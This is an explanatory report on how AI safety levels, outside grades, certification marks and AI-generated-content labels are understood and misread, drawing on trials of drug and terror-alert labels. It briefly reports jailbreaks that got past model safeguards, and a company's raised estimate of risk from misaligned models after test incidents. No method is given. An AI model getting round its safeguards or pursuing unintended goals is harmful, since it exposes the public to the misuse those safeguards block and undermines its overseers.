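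A calculation with invented numbers shows that the level doesn't measure the odds of harm. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has passed the threshold, and that a model past it would, without safeguards, add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Suppose safeguards would prevent nine in ten of these extra attacks. The expected increase is 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000 a year, without safeguards and 1 in 50,000 with them. Better tests might raise the 20% to 90%, and better safeguards might stop 99 in 100 of the extra attacks, but the model's level would be High in every case.

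### "This model is dangerous"

The headlines about ChatGPT Agent left out most of these steps.

Fortune ran the headline *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), though the article reports further down that OpenAI classified the model as high bio-risk out of caution. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), and International Business Times UK's, *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*, were equally blunt. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, was also dramatic, but the article quoted OpenAI's caveat in full.

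| OpenAI's position | In the headline |
|---|---|
| We are treating the model as if it had the capability | It "has the ability to aid" (Nolan) |
| High *capability* | "High Bio-Risk" (International Business Times UK) |
| The capability calls for safeguards, which are now on | It "raises bioterror risk" (Semafor) |

Changing "capability" to "risk" misreads the label as a statement of odds. Capability is only a potential source of harm. The risk also depends on how many people try to make a weapon, whether they can get materials and laboratory skills, and whether the safeguards stop them.

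The journalists had some excuse, however. Nolan notes that under OpenAI's framework, a model that really is High could make terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent. So the definition does concern risk, though only for a model without safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, also wrote on social media that "the risk is very real", before adding that the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. Reporters who wrote that OpenAI had warned of a risk were repeating what one of its staff had said.

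Anthropic's wording caused similar difficulty for people who follow AI closely. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, described Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3" and then explained that Anthropic hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. A commenter on the article's Effective Altruism Forum post was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

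The commenter's confusion was reasonable. Anthropic had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards in October 2024, so a model couldn't "reach" ASL-3 in May 2025. But in its report on Opus 4, Anthropic still used the old language and wrote of "ASL-3 models" and an "ASL-3 capabilities threshold."

### "This model has been made safe"

The opposite mistake is to take the safeguards as proof that the danger is gone. This is a form of mistaking a label for approval, except that the approval comes from the company selling the product.

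News stories about Opus 4 leaned this way as well. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, describes tighter measures against misuse and theft, and the headline suggests that the work was finished. But the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, though the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic designed them to stop long, repeated help with a weapon, not to withhold single facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. The company expected its first version to be imperfect, and outside testers had already found a few working jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), which Anthropic then dealt with.

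The security half of ASL-3 had also changed on 14 May, eight days before the release, when Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible, since one thief is a smaller problem than a trick that anyone can copy from the internet. But the label stayed the same, so a reader who had studied ASL-3 in April would have been wrong about what it required in June.

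Anthropic has since made the stronger claim itself, introducing Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (9 June 2026) as a model "we've made safe for general use". On the same page, Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes some questions to a less capable model, and that Fable 5's cybersecurity skills could cause serious damage without safeguards.

About three weeks later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 was returning after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. A new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is impressive, but it doesn't cover techniques that nobody has found yet. Officials imposed the controls because the safeguards failed, so their decision is not evidence of how they understand safety levels. Politicians seem to have said little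 in public about the levels.

Fable and Mythos show why both misreadings are wrong. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to organisations that apply and are approved. A test of raw capability would give both the same result. The danger from each depends on who uses it and what its safeguards block, so a single label for the model can't describe both products.

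The public also can't tell from the term "ASL-3" whether a company's safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that the filters had been off for some contractors' exchanges for eleven months. The disclosure counts in favour of publishing risk reports, which give far more information than a safety level.

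Those reports come closer to what people want to know because, unlike ASL-3, they describe risk. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in September that this reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings have no numbers attached, and a risk of catastrophe that one person calls "low" may alarm another. Experts can also disagree about whether the evidence supports a rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low.

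A lower level can also reassure people too much. Sonnet 4 had fewer protections than Opus 4 because Anthropic judged it less capable of helping to make weapons. Its ASL-2 rating did not mean that it gave better medical advice, leaked less personal data or was kinder to a distressed teenager. Anthropic says that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that it handles other harms elsewhere.

### How outside raters grade companies and products

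The harms that company levels omit are among those that outside raters examine. Three of the best-known schemes grade different things.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Eight experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, based on 35 indicators drawn from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The areas included how the company assesses risk, how much harm its products do now, how it governs itself and whether it has a plan for controlling AI that far surpasses people. The experts graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, so even the best company could get a poor grade. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned a C+, Google DeepMind earned a C, and the other five companies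 earned grades around D. No company got more than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI.

An overall grade averages the six areas, so it can hide a bad result in one. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D 1 point, a company with five Bs and one D would average about 2.7, or a B−. A reader who saw only the B− might not know about the D, even if it was in the area that worried the panel most.

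MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. The consortium sends each system 12,000 prompts, which it keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. Other AI models then judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. The grade depends on how often replies break the rules, mostly compared with a reference made from two small, relatively safe models that anyone can download.

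| AILuminate grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

Four of the five grades therefore compare a chatbot with a reference that can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 0.8%. The chatbot is graded Very Good because its rate is less than half the reference's. If MLCommons later chose a reference that broke the rules in only 1% of replies, the same chatbot would drop to Good without having changed.

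Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews films and apps for families, rates AI products as minimal, moderate, high or unacceptable risk for children and teenagers. In September 2025 it rated two versions of Google's Gemini high risk, one for children under 13 and one for teenagers. It thought both were essentially the adult product with some safety features added. By then it had rated ChatGPT moderate, and it had rated Meta AI and Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, unacceptable.

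### Three verdicts on Claude

Claude's maker has done well and badly at about the same time, depending on who was grading.

| Rater | Result | What the rater graded | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C+ | Anthropic as a company | Fixed standards for a responsible developer |
| MLCommons, December 2024 | Very Good | Replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two small open models |
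| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Minimal risk | Claude as a product for adults | What the charity thinks suitable for young people |

All three results can be accurate, though a parent who saw them together might think one of the raters had made a mistake. A chatbot can refuse nearly every dangerous request on a test while its maker has no convincing plan for controlling far more powerful systems, and only the C+ takes account of that missing plan. Claude's minimal-risk rating partly reflects Anthropic's requirement that users be adults, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a 14-year-old used it anyway.

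Neither result describes Fable 5.2. The models MLCommons tested in 2024 were long out of date by the end of 2025, while the Future of Life Institute judged what the company had done up to that autumn.

A company's own safety levels and outside grades also measure different things. A model can require ASL-3 protections because it knows a lot of biology and also be graded Very Good at refusing dangerous requests. Its refusals are one of the ways those protections work.

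### Objections to the grades

Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the AI Safety Index did not take account of all its safety work. The institute partly addresses this by letting companies report non-public work in a questionnaire, but not all of them return it. A company that keeps good work secret and doesn't return the questionnaire will look much like one that does none, so the grade partly measures openness. There is a case for grading openness, because outsiders can't rely on safeguards they can't check, but it isn't what people usually mean by "safe".

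The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and it chose the indicators and the panel. Critics can fairly argue that a group with other priorities would have given less weight to plans for superhuman AI. But eight outside experts gave the low marks, so a claim that the institute invented them would be harder to defend.

After Common Sense Media criticized Gemini, Google conceded that some replies to young users had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards. But it suspected that the charity had tested features that under-18s can't use, and it couldn't check because it hadn't seen the questions. If a rater publishes its questions, companies can prepare for them, but if it keeps them secret, its verdicts are hard to dispute. Common Sense Media also rates a product made by OpenAI, with which it announced a partnership in 2024.

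AILuminate is limited by its use of single prompts from people who make little effort to elicit unsafe answers. The paper introducing the benchmark acknowledges this, along with errors by automated judges. In October 2025, MLCommons partly addressed the criticism with a trial version of a second test, which uses jailbreaks. Safety scores for 39 text models fell by an average of about 20 percentage points under attack. A Very Good grade on the original test is therefore a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will see but a poor one to what a determined criminal could get the model to produce.

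### What people probably make of the levels and grades

Nobody seems to have published a test of what the public thinks "ASL-3", "High capability" or a C+ for safety means. The headlines and the forum comment show that some readers and writers blurred the distinctions, but not how many people came to believe the blurred version. Any claim about how the public reads these labels is an inference from how the labels work and from research on other products.

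The most likely error with ASL-3 is to misread what a higher number means. Anthropic modelled its levels on laboratory biosafety levels, where level 4 means both the most dangerous germs and the strictest precautions. Someone who knows only that Opus 4 is at level 3 and Sonnet 4 is at level 2 could conclude that Opus is more dangerous or that it is safer. Both guesses are reasonable, because a higher level reflects both a greater capability for harm and more protection against it.

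"High" and "Critical" probably cause mostly alarm, because people use the same words for wildfire warnings and intensive care patients. They are also easy to compare with the EU's "high-risk" tier, but that tier can include software that ranks CVs but can't help anyone make a weapon, while excluding a general-purpose model rated High in biology.

The closest evidence on how people misread outside grades comes from FDA's trials of health claims, in which people partly took a grade for the science behind a claim as a grade for the food. Customers may similarly take a company's C+ as a grade for its chatbot, or a chatbot's "Very Good" rating as a sign that its maker is responsible. A C+ may also sound like a pass, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it to companies it thought had no adequate plan for the most dangerous systems they hoped to build.

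## What have experiments with AI labels and certification marks found?

Someone who takes a C+ as a pass is guessing what a panel of experts decided. Researchers can check such guesses about prescription drugs because approval has a fixed legal meaning.

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, American doctors who studied how people understand medical information, published a trial with 2,944 adults from a national research panel. Among the participants, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong, because the FDA approves a drug when it concludes the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use. An approved drug may have only a modest benefit, and some approved cancer drugs have severe side effects.

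Schwartz and Woloshin asked people what approval guaranteed, so their study is direct evidence of the approval misreading. They also tested whether a short explanation changed how people chose between two approved drugs. Researchers had shown that one cholesterol drug prevented heart attacks, but only that the other lowered cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that prevented heart attacks, compared with 71% of people who first read that lowering cholesterol doesn't always help patients. A similar note that new drugs' side effects may take years to emerge raised the share choosing an older heartburn drug from 34% to 53%. Telling people which kind of drug to ask for had no further effect.

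The drug notes may have worked better than the explanations of "hazard" in the phone experiments because the notes concerned a choice the reader was about to make, although that choice was hypothetical.

### What the CE mark on an AI system certifies

Unlike drug approval, the CE mark often doesn't follow a review by a public body. Manufacturers put it on toys, phone chargers and many other goods sold in the EU to declare that the product meets the EU rules for its type. The EU doesn't award the mark, and the mark doesn't show where the product was made.

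The mark on a high-risk AI system is a declaration that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Who has to check this beforehand depends on the kind of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before the mark goes on |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise usually an outside body |
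| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require, often an outside body |

A company that makes CV-ranking software would assess its own compliance in three steps. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documents to see whether the software complies, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the mark.

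Letting providers assess themselves is defensible because they know their systems best, authorities can inspect the systems later, and false declarations are illegal. But a reader who sees only the mark can't tell how much outside scrutiny a system has had. If an outside body helped check production or quality management, its four-digit number appears beside the mark, but few people can be expected to look for it.

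There seems to be no trial of the CE mark comparable to the one on drug approval, so there is no reliable figure for how many people think a public authority has tested a product that carries it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* that some manufacturers use the mark on goods that don't meet EU standards. Other organisations responded with extra quality labels, which added to consumers' confusion.

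Their Swiss survey also suggests that few people want self-declaration. Asked who should award a trust label for AI, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Someone who assumes that marks work as they think they should would therefore misread the CE mark on most Annex III systems, which is self-declared.

### Do certification labels raise trust?

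Scharowski and colleagues ran an early test of whether a certification label changes how people feel about an AI system. They used the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation awards to digital services after an outside audit against 35 criteria. The 302 survey respondents matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100 before and after learning that the system had the label.

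Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose. But the survey had no comparison group, and everyone gave the second rating after answering a series of questions about the label. Some people may therefore have raised their scores because they could see what the researchers were interested in. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though it had no part in the analysis.

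Later experiments fixed the main weakness by showing the label to only some participants. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a plain "trustworthy AI" label and a text explaining what it meant. They rated MyJob about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw no label, both for competence and for qualities such as caring about applicants.

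The second experiment, with 232 people, added a fuller label that listed seven EU principles for trustworthy AI. Both labels raised trust, and the fuller one raised it more. The third recruited 846 people to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, and included low-stakes systems that recommended music and television series. The label helped there too, about as much for a music recommender as for a system that screened job applicants.

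Trusting a labelled system isn't in itself a misreading of the label. Participants in the third experiment read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system, and anyone who believed this had a good reason to trust the system more. But the system was fictional, so it had no actual reliability by which to judge whether people trusted it too much.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The plain label raised people's intention to use the same invented system by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 points in the second. The fuller label raised intention to use by about 0.6 points in the third. The third experiment is probably the best guide because it was broader, while the first two had small samples recruited through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany.

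*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that a trust label for AI increased trust. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels work best for systems that people trust moderately, and do little for those they already trust or strongly distrust. The Swiss results loosely fit this suggestion, since the label had less effect for low-stakes systems, which people trusted more to begin with, but the British results fit it less well.

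### A traffic light without thresholds

A certification label is either present or absent, whereas a graded label can also show that a product did badly. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a graded label that looked like a horizontal traffic light, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low.

Her 100 participants, German speakers living in Germany or Austria, each saw 16 invented products, half smart fridges and half voice assistants. Each product had a computer-generated picture and a made-up brand. A quarter had no label, and the rest had a label in one of the three colours. Half of the products had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." Participants rated how much they trusted each product, how acceptable they found it and whether they would use it.

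All three ratings rose from red to yellow to green. People would also pay more for a better colour, with the biggest premium for green over red. The slogans made no difference, but they were vague, and a concrete claim, such as a percentage gain in productivity, might have had an effect.

Participants had read short descriptions of seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI and knew that the label's colour showed how well a product met them overall. They did not know what score a product needed for a green label, or how each criterion counted towards that score. They could not tell what colour a fridge would get if it protected personal data well but made dangerous mistakes. Pfeuffer left the thresholds out deliberately, because she wanted to test the label itself and thinks that nobody yet has good enough criteria for scoring real products.

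Participants had been given the order of the colours, so it was sensible for them to prefer green to red. But if people respond to a colour without knowing the criteria behind it, a scheme with weak criteria could earn as much trust as one with strong criteria. Pfeuffer tentatively suggests that such labels work whatever their exact criteria, because an earlier study with different criteria gave similar results.

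In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested graphic and text labels with 102 people. Both labels showed how well the same kinds of products protected data. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the level of protection shown went up. The text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than the graphic ones, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for a better graphic label. A company might therefore prefer the graphic version even if its customers felt more at ease with the text. The study doesn't show which version people understood better, because Pfeuffer didn't ask them to explain either.

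The 2026 experiment also found that people rated brands about the same whatever colour their products had carried. This is slight evidence against the worry that customers will confuse a grade for a chatbot with a grade for the company behind it. But participants saw each brand with a product only once, and Pfeuffer notes that one pairing is rarely enough to change opinions of a brand.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. They may have understood the criteria better, or they may have been readier to act on a rating. Pfeuffer warns that people who already distrusted a product had little room to trust it less, which could have produced part of the pattern. Of the 100 participants, 71 were men and most were highly educated, so the study can't establish how the wider public would respond.

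### Can readers say what the label certifies?

The experiments measure trust much more carefully than understanding. The best evidence on understanding comes from 12 interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held alongside their survey. The researchers showed interviewees the four headings on the Swiss label and compared what each person expected with the official definitions.

| Heading on the label | Interviewees whose expectation matched the definition |
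|---|---|
| Security | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 2 of 12 |

Under the last heading, the foundation checks things like whether the service treats users equally and whether it sets different prices based on their data. "Fair" can mean many other things, and one interviewee, a retired teacher, complained that such terms were too subjective to measure. Yet the 302 survey respondents rated the importance of this criterion at an average of 81 out of 100, higher than reliability. It seems people can value a criterion before they know what auditors check under it.

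Interviewees also noticed that none of the headings covered how often the AI gave the right answer, and some thought a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with the label to one without, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

The later experiments don't fill this gap. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the label worked as intended, so they can't show that participants understood it. The fuller label may have won more trust because people read the seven principles and found them convincing, or because a longer list looked more thorough. Pfeuffer used attention checks to confirm that people had followed the instructions, but these don't show whether people understood what a yellow light implied about a fridge.

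Even people who work with AI can misunderstand a simple label, as Fischer and colleagues found when they interviewed 16 practitioners about labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. All but one of the practitioners had hands-on experience with AI. The labels showed how well an AI model performed and how much energy it used. One interviewee compared them to the labels on washing machines, and another said they led to a decision immediately. When a label saves time, people are less likely to check what it leaves out.

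Participants in these experiments weren't asked how likely a labelled system was to cause harm, or how severe the harm would be. The results therefore can't show whether people make the odds misreading with AI labels, and neither can the study of legal tiers by Lima and colleagues.

### What people make of an unlabelled product

In both of Pfeuffer's studies, people judged products with no label much like products with an intermediate label. In the 2026 study, average trust in the unlabelled products was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

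Pfeuffer calls this a bias because people had no information that would justify an intermediate rating, which seems a little harsh. Someone who knows nothing about a product still has to guess its rating, and the middle was a fair guess in the 2026 study because participants saw equal numbers of red, yellow and green labels. It would be a poor guess if companies could choose whether to display their rating, as they can with Nutri-Score.

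De Almeida and colleagues found that a label on one system can lower trust in an unlabelled one. In their third experiment, some people saw a labelled system and then an unlabelled one, while others saw two unlabelled systems. The table gives the average ratings, out of 7, for the second system. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Rating of the second system | After a labelled system | After an unlabelled system |
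|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Emotional trust* | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The drop of about 0.3 points is small but plausible, and the sample was large enough to detect it. However, every unlabelled system came with a statement that it had "not received a certification label". Real products don't advertise that, so shoppers would have to notice the missing label. Many might not, so the effect could be weaker outside the experiment. It could also be stronger if most competing products carried the label.

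Whether distrust of an unlabelled system is a mistake depends on the scheme. Scharowski and colleagues point out that under a voluntary scheme like the Swiss one, nobody can tell a product that failed its audit from one that was never audited. The AI Act makes a CE mark compulsory for some systems, but most AI doesn't need one. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a missing mark would be a warning sign on a newly released CV ranker but not on a program that summarises books. A reader would have to know the Act's risk tiers to tell these cases apart.

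Pfeuffer cites a 2023 international survey suggesting that people often assume, without good grounds, that safeguards for AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring already exist. This assumption doesn't come from labels, and it may keep people from noticing when a mark is missing.

### "AI-generated" as a verdict on truth

Labels on AI-generated images indicate where a picture came from, not whether the accompanying claim is true. A campaign group could illustrate accurate figures with a generated picture, and someone could put a false caption on a real photograph.

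Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people confuse an image being AI-generated with the claim beside it being false. The team, led from CISPA, a German information security research centre, surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU in April 2025. Each person judged 24 simulated social media posts, answering yes or no to questions such as whether a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. Twelve posts had real photographs and twelve had AI-generated images, and half the claims in each group were true.

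One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every generated image, and a third saw the same labels with some errors. The second and third groups knew that the platform was using labels. The table compares them with the group that saw none.

| Post | Effect of having labels in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI-generated image | People believed it less |
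| False claim, real photograph | People believed it more |
| True claim, real photograph | No significant change |

The labels raised the share of false claims people recognised beside AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people seem to have treated the label as evidence of whether the claim was true. They became more doubtful of true claims with AI-generated images and more willing to believe false ones with real photographs.

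Overall, people shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability with a score that separates it from a general tendency to answer yes or no, and that is zero for pure guessing. The score fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For someone who doesn't favor either answer, that is the difference between judging about 59 and 58 posts out of 100 correctly. The decline was only just statistically significant.

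In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, CISPA's summary of the study, Koltermann (2026) describes unlabelled content as more likely to seem true. This is slightly broader than the result, because labels did not significantly change belief in true claims with real photographs. They did increase belief in false claims with real photographs, but the reason is uncertain. People may have made a missing-label inference, assuming that the platform would flag anything false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the labels drew attention to AI fakes and away from the older tactic of misusing real pictures.

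By design, a label in this experiment gave no clue to whether a claim was true, because half the claims beside AI images were true. Real feeds may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 posts are false, and that 50 of the false posts and none of the true ones use AI images. If the platform labels all 50, about 16% of the unlabeled posts (150 of 950) are false, compared with 20% of all posts. A missing label would then be a slight reason for confidence in a post. If the platform labeled only half of the AI images, about 18% of the unlabeled posts would be false, and a missing label would be almost no reason for confidence.

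People relied on the labels even when the labelling had errors. In the group with errors, a third of the generated images had no label, and people judged the false claims beside generated images less accurately than the group with correct labels did. People were also poor at spotting errors. In the group with correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images. Of those who saw labels, 76% still wanted them on real platforms.

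Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research on how people interpret AI labels. Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly connected "AI Generated" with content made by AI, whereas "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" suggested an intention to mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers had assumed that AI wrote the whole article. So people can understand the words on a label and still misjudge how much of the content it covers.

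### The EU's icon for AI-generated content

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes (images, sound or video that could pass for genuine) to disclose that the content was made with AI. In December 2025, the first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice proposed a common icon built around a two-letter abbreviation, such as "AI" in English or "KI" in German.

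A shared icon would spare people from learning a different symbol on every platform, and participants in the CISPA focus groups wanted that consistency. But the CISPA survey tested the full phrase "AI-Generated", so its results don't show how people would interpret a two-letter abbreviation. An abbreviation leaves more doubt about whether AI made the whole picture or only removed a lamp post from the background. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran into this problem in 2024, when photographers complained that its "Made with AI" label was appearing on their own pictures. It changed the wording to "AI info", which sounds less like an accusation but is also less clear.

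A missing icon would be harder still to interpret. Most focus group participants wanted a label on every AI-generated image, and people who expect that will read too much into an unlabelled one. The Act doesn't require disclosure from people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons, or for generated pictures that nobody would mistake for real ones. People who want to deceive the public can also ignore the requirement. An unlabelled picture of a riot may therefore be a genuine photograph, or an AI-generated image whose maker had no obligation, or no intention, to label it.

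## Which label designs reduce the confusion, and what would they look like for AI?

Few people have seen an AI tier or icon on a product yet, so regulators can still change the designs before people get used to them. Replacing a label that people have relied on for years is harder. American officials replaced pregnancy labels on drugs and the terrorism alert system, and the EU replaced its energy ratings on appliances.

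### The pregnancy letters

From 1979, FDA required a letter (A, B, C, D or X) on most prescription drugs to describe their use in pregnancy. An A meant that good studies in pregnant women had found no risk to the fetus, and an X meant that the risks clearly outweighed any benefit. FDA designed the letters to show the type and amount of data available, but doctors took them for grades of risk, according to *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (Byrne, Saucedo and Spong, 2020).

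The FDA's former pregnancy categories for drugs were easy to misread as a scale of rising risk, because letters in order look like school grades. But a C could mean either that a drug had harmed animal fetuses or that nobody had tested it in pregnancy. The later letters also took account of benefit, so of two equally risky drugs, one for a dangerous illness could get a D and one for a minor illness an X.

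In 2009 a research firm interviewed 54 health care providers for FDA. Many relied almost exclusively on the pregnancy-risk letter on a drug's label, according to FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014). This rule, which took effect in June 2015, replaced the letters with a written summary of the evidence. An earlier draft kept a kind of grade, using phrases such as "moderate likelihood of increased risk", but FDA dropped them after public comments.

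The new text has to give the rates of miscarriage and major birth defects across all American pregnancies. If human data show that a drug raises a risk, the manufacturer must compare that risk with the risk for women who have the same illness but didn't take the drug. IARC left baselines like these out of its 2011 release on phones. The manufacturer must also state when there are no human data, which is common. Byrne and colleagues found human pregnancy data for only 31 of the 290 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019.

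Doctors did not readily adopt the new text. Namazy's *Physicians' Perspective of the New PLLR* presents an early 2018 survey of members of the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology. Of the 126 who responded, 56% didn't know about the change and 76% used the letters instead of the summary. Only 29% found a sample summary concise, and one complained that "on a busy clinical day this is a lot of reading". Yet 73% of those who answered found its information on background risk and on the risks of the illness helpful.

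Only about one in twelve of the invited members took part, and many older drugs still carried letters at the time, so the survey probably isn't a fair measure of the reform. But a later survey of 184 members was no more encouraging. AAAAI's *How are clinicians adapting to the removal of the pregnancy letter category* (2020) reports that 95% were still using the letters to make prescribing decisions.

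A randomised survey of 162 providers isolated the effect of the category letter. All of them read the same cases and drug information, but only some saw the letter. Those who didn't see it were less likely to prescribe drugs in categories B and C, while the letter made no significant difference for A or D. The letters B and C apparently reassured providers more than the evidence alone did.

Whether the extra caution helps depends on the patient. Poorly controlled asthma raises the risk of premature birth, yet Namazy cites an Australian study in which over a quarter of family doctors said they would tell pregnant patients with well-controlled asthma to reduce or stop their medicine. Removing a label that people misread as reassurance can therefore cause harm if its replacement makes them too cautious.

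*Pregnancy Labeling Needs Clearer, More Consistent Language, US FDA Panel Says*, in the drug-industry trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that an FDA advisory panel reviewing the new text in March 2018 disliked stock phrases such as "limited data". The panel's chair, Susan Blalock, expected ten inexperienced clinicians to interpret two of the phrases in ten different ways. She wondered whether FDA had discarded what was useful in the old system along with its faults. Lynne Yao of FDA replied that the old system was "horrible" and that people had used it incorrectly. Some panellists wanted a chart or a star rating for the strength of the data, which would be similar to the old letters but with a single, stated meaning.

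The change has also been slow. A decade after the rule, senators including Maggie Hassan wrote in a letter that 17 drugs on the market still didn't comply.

### The terror colours

The pregnancy letters described evidence, but people read them as levels of risk. The colours of the US Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002, were meant to describe risk directly. They ran from green, for a low risk of terrorist attack, through blue, yellow and orange to red, for a severe risk.

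In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen explain why the colours failed. The president's directive defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, but it set no criteria for "high" or "severe". The American Psychological Association pointed out that people interpret such words differently and suggested separating the two measures, so that yellow might stand for a "low probability of a high-severity event".

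The level also hardly moved. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Zuckerman (2012) counts 17 changes, none of them to green or blue. If yellow is the lowest level people ever see, they can't learn from it whether today's risk differs from yesterday's. Trust suffered as well. In an August 2004 survey, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

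Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, note that the government modelled its colour-coded terrorism alerts on a successful system for forest fires. Fire officials have long records of how often fires start in given conditions, but terrorism officials have no comparable data, and terrorists adapt to the precautions that a warning prompts.

In 2009 a government task force reviewed the US colour-coded terrorism alerts and found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to its report as quoted by Truthdig. It recommended lowering a raised alert within 15 days and, according to Security Debrief, called for written criteria and a protocol for applying them. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", each with an end date and details of the threat.

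The new system avoided permanent alarm because it had not issued a single alert by May 2015, according to a Stanford thesis by Grossman (2015). The department later added bulletins about general threats, but *DHS Could Do More to Address the Threats of Domestic Terrorism* (2022), an audit by its inspector general, found that the department's advisories might not arrive in time for people to protect themselves. A label that appears only when there is something specific to report can't lose its effect through overuse, but when no label appears, the public may wonder whether that means they are safe.

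### The energy label

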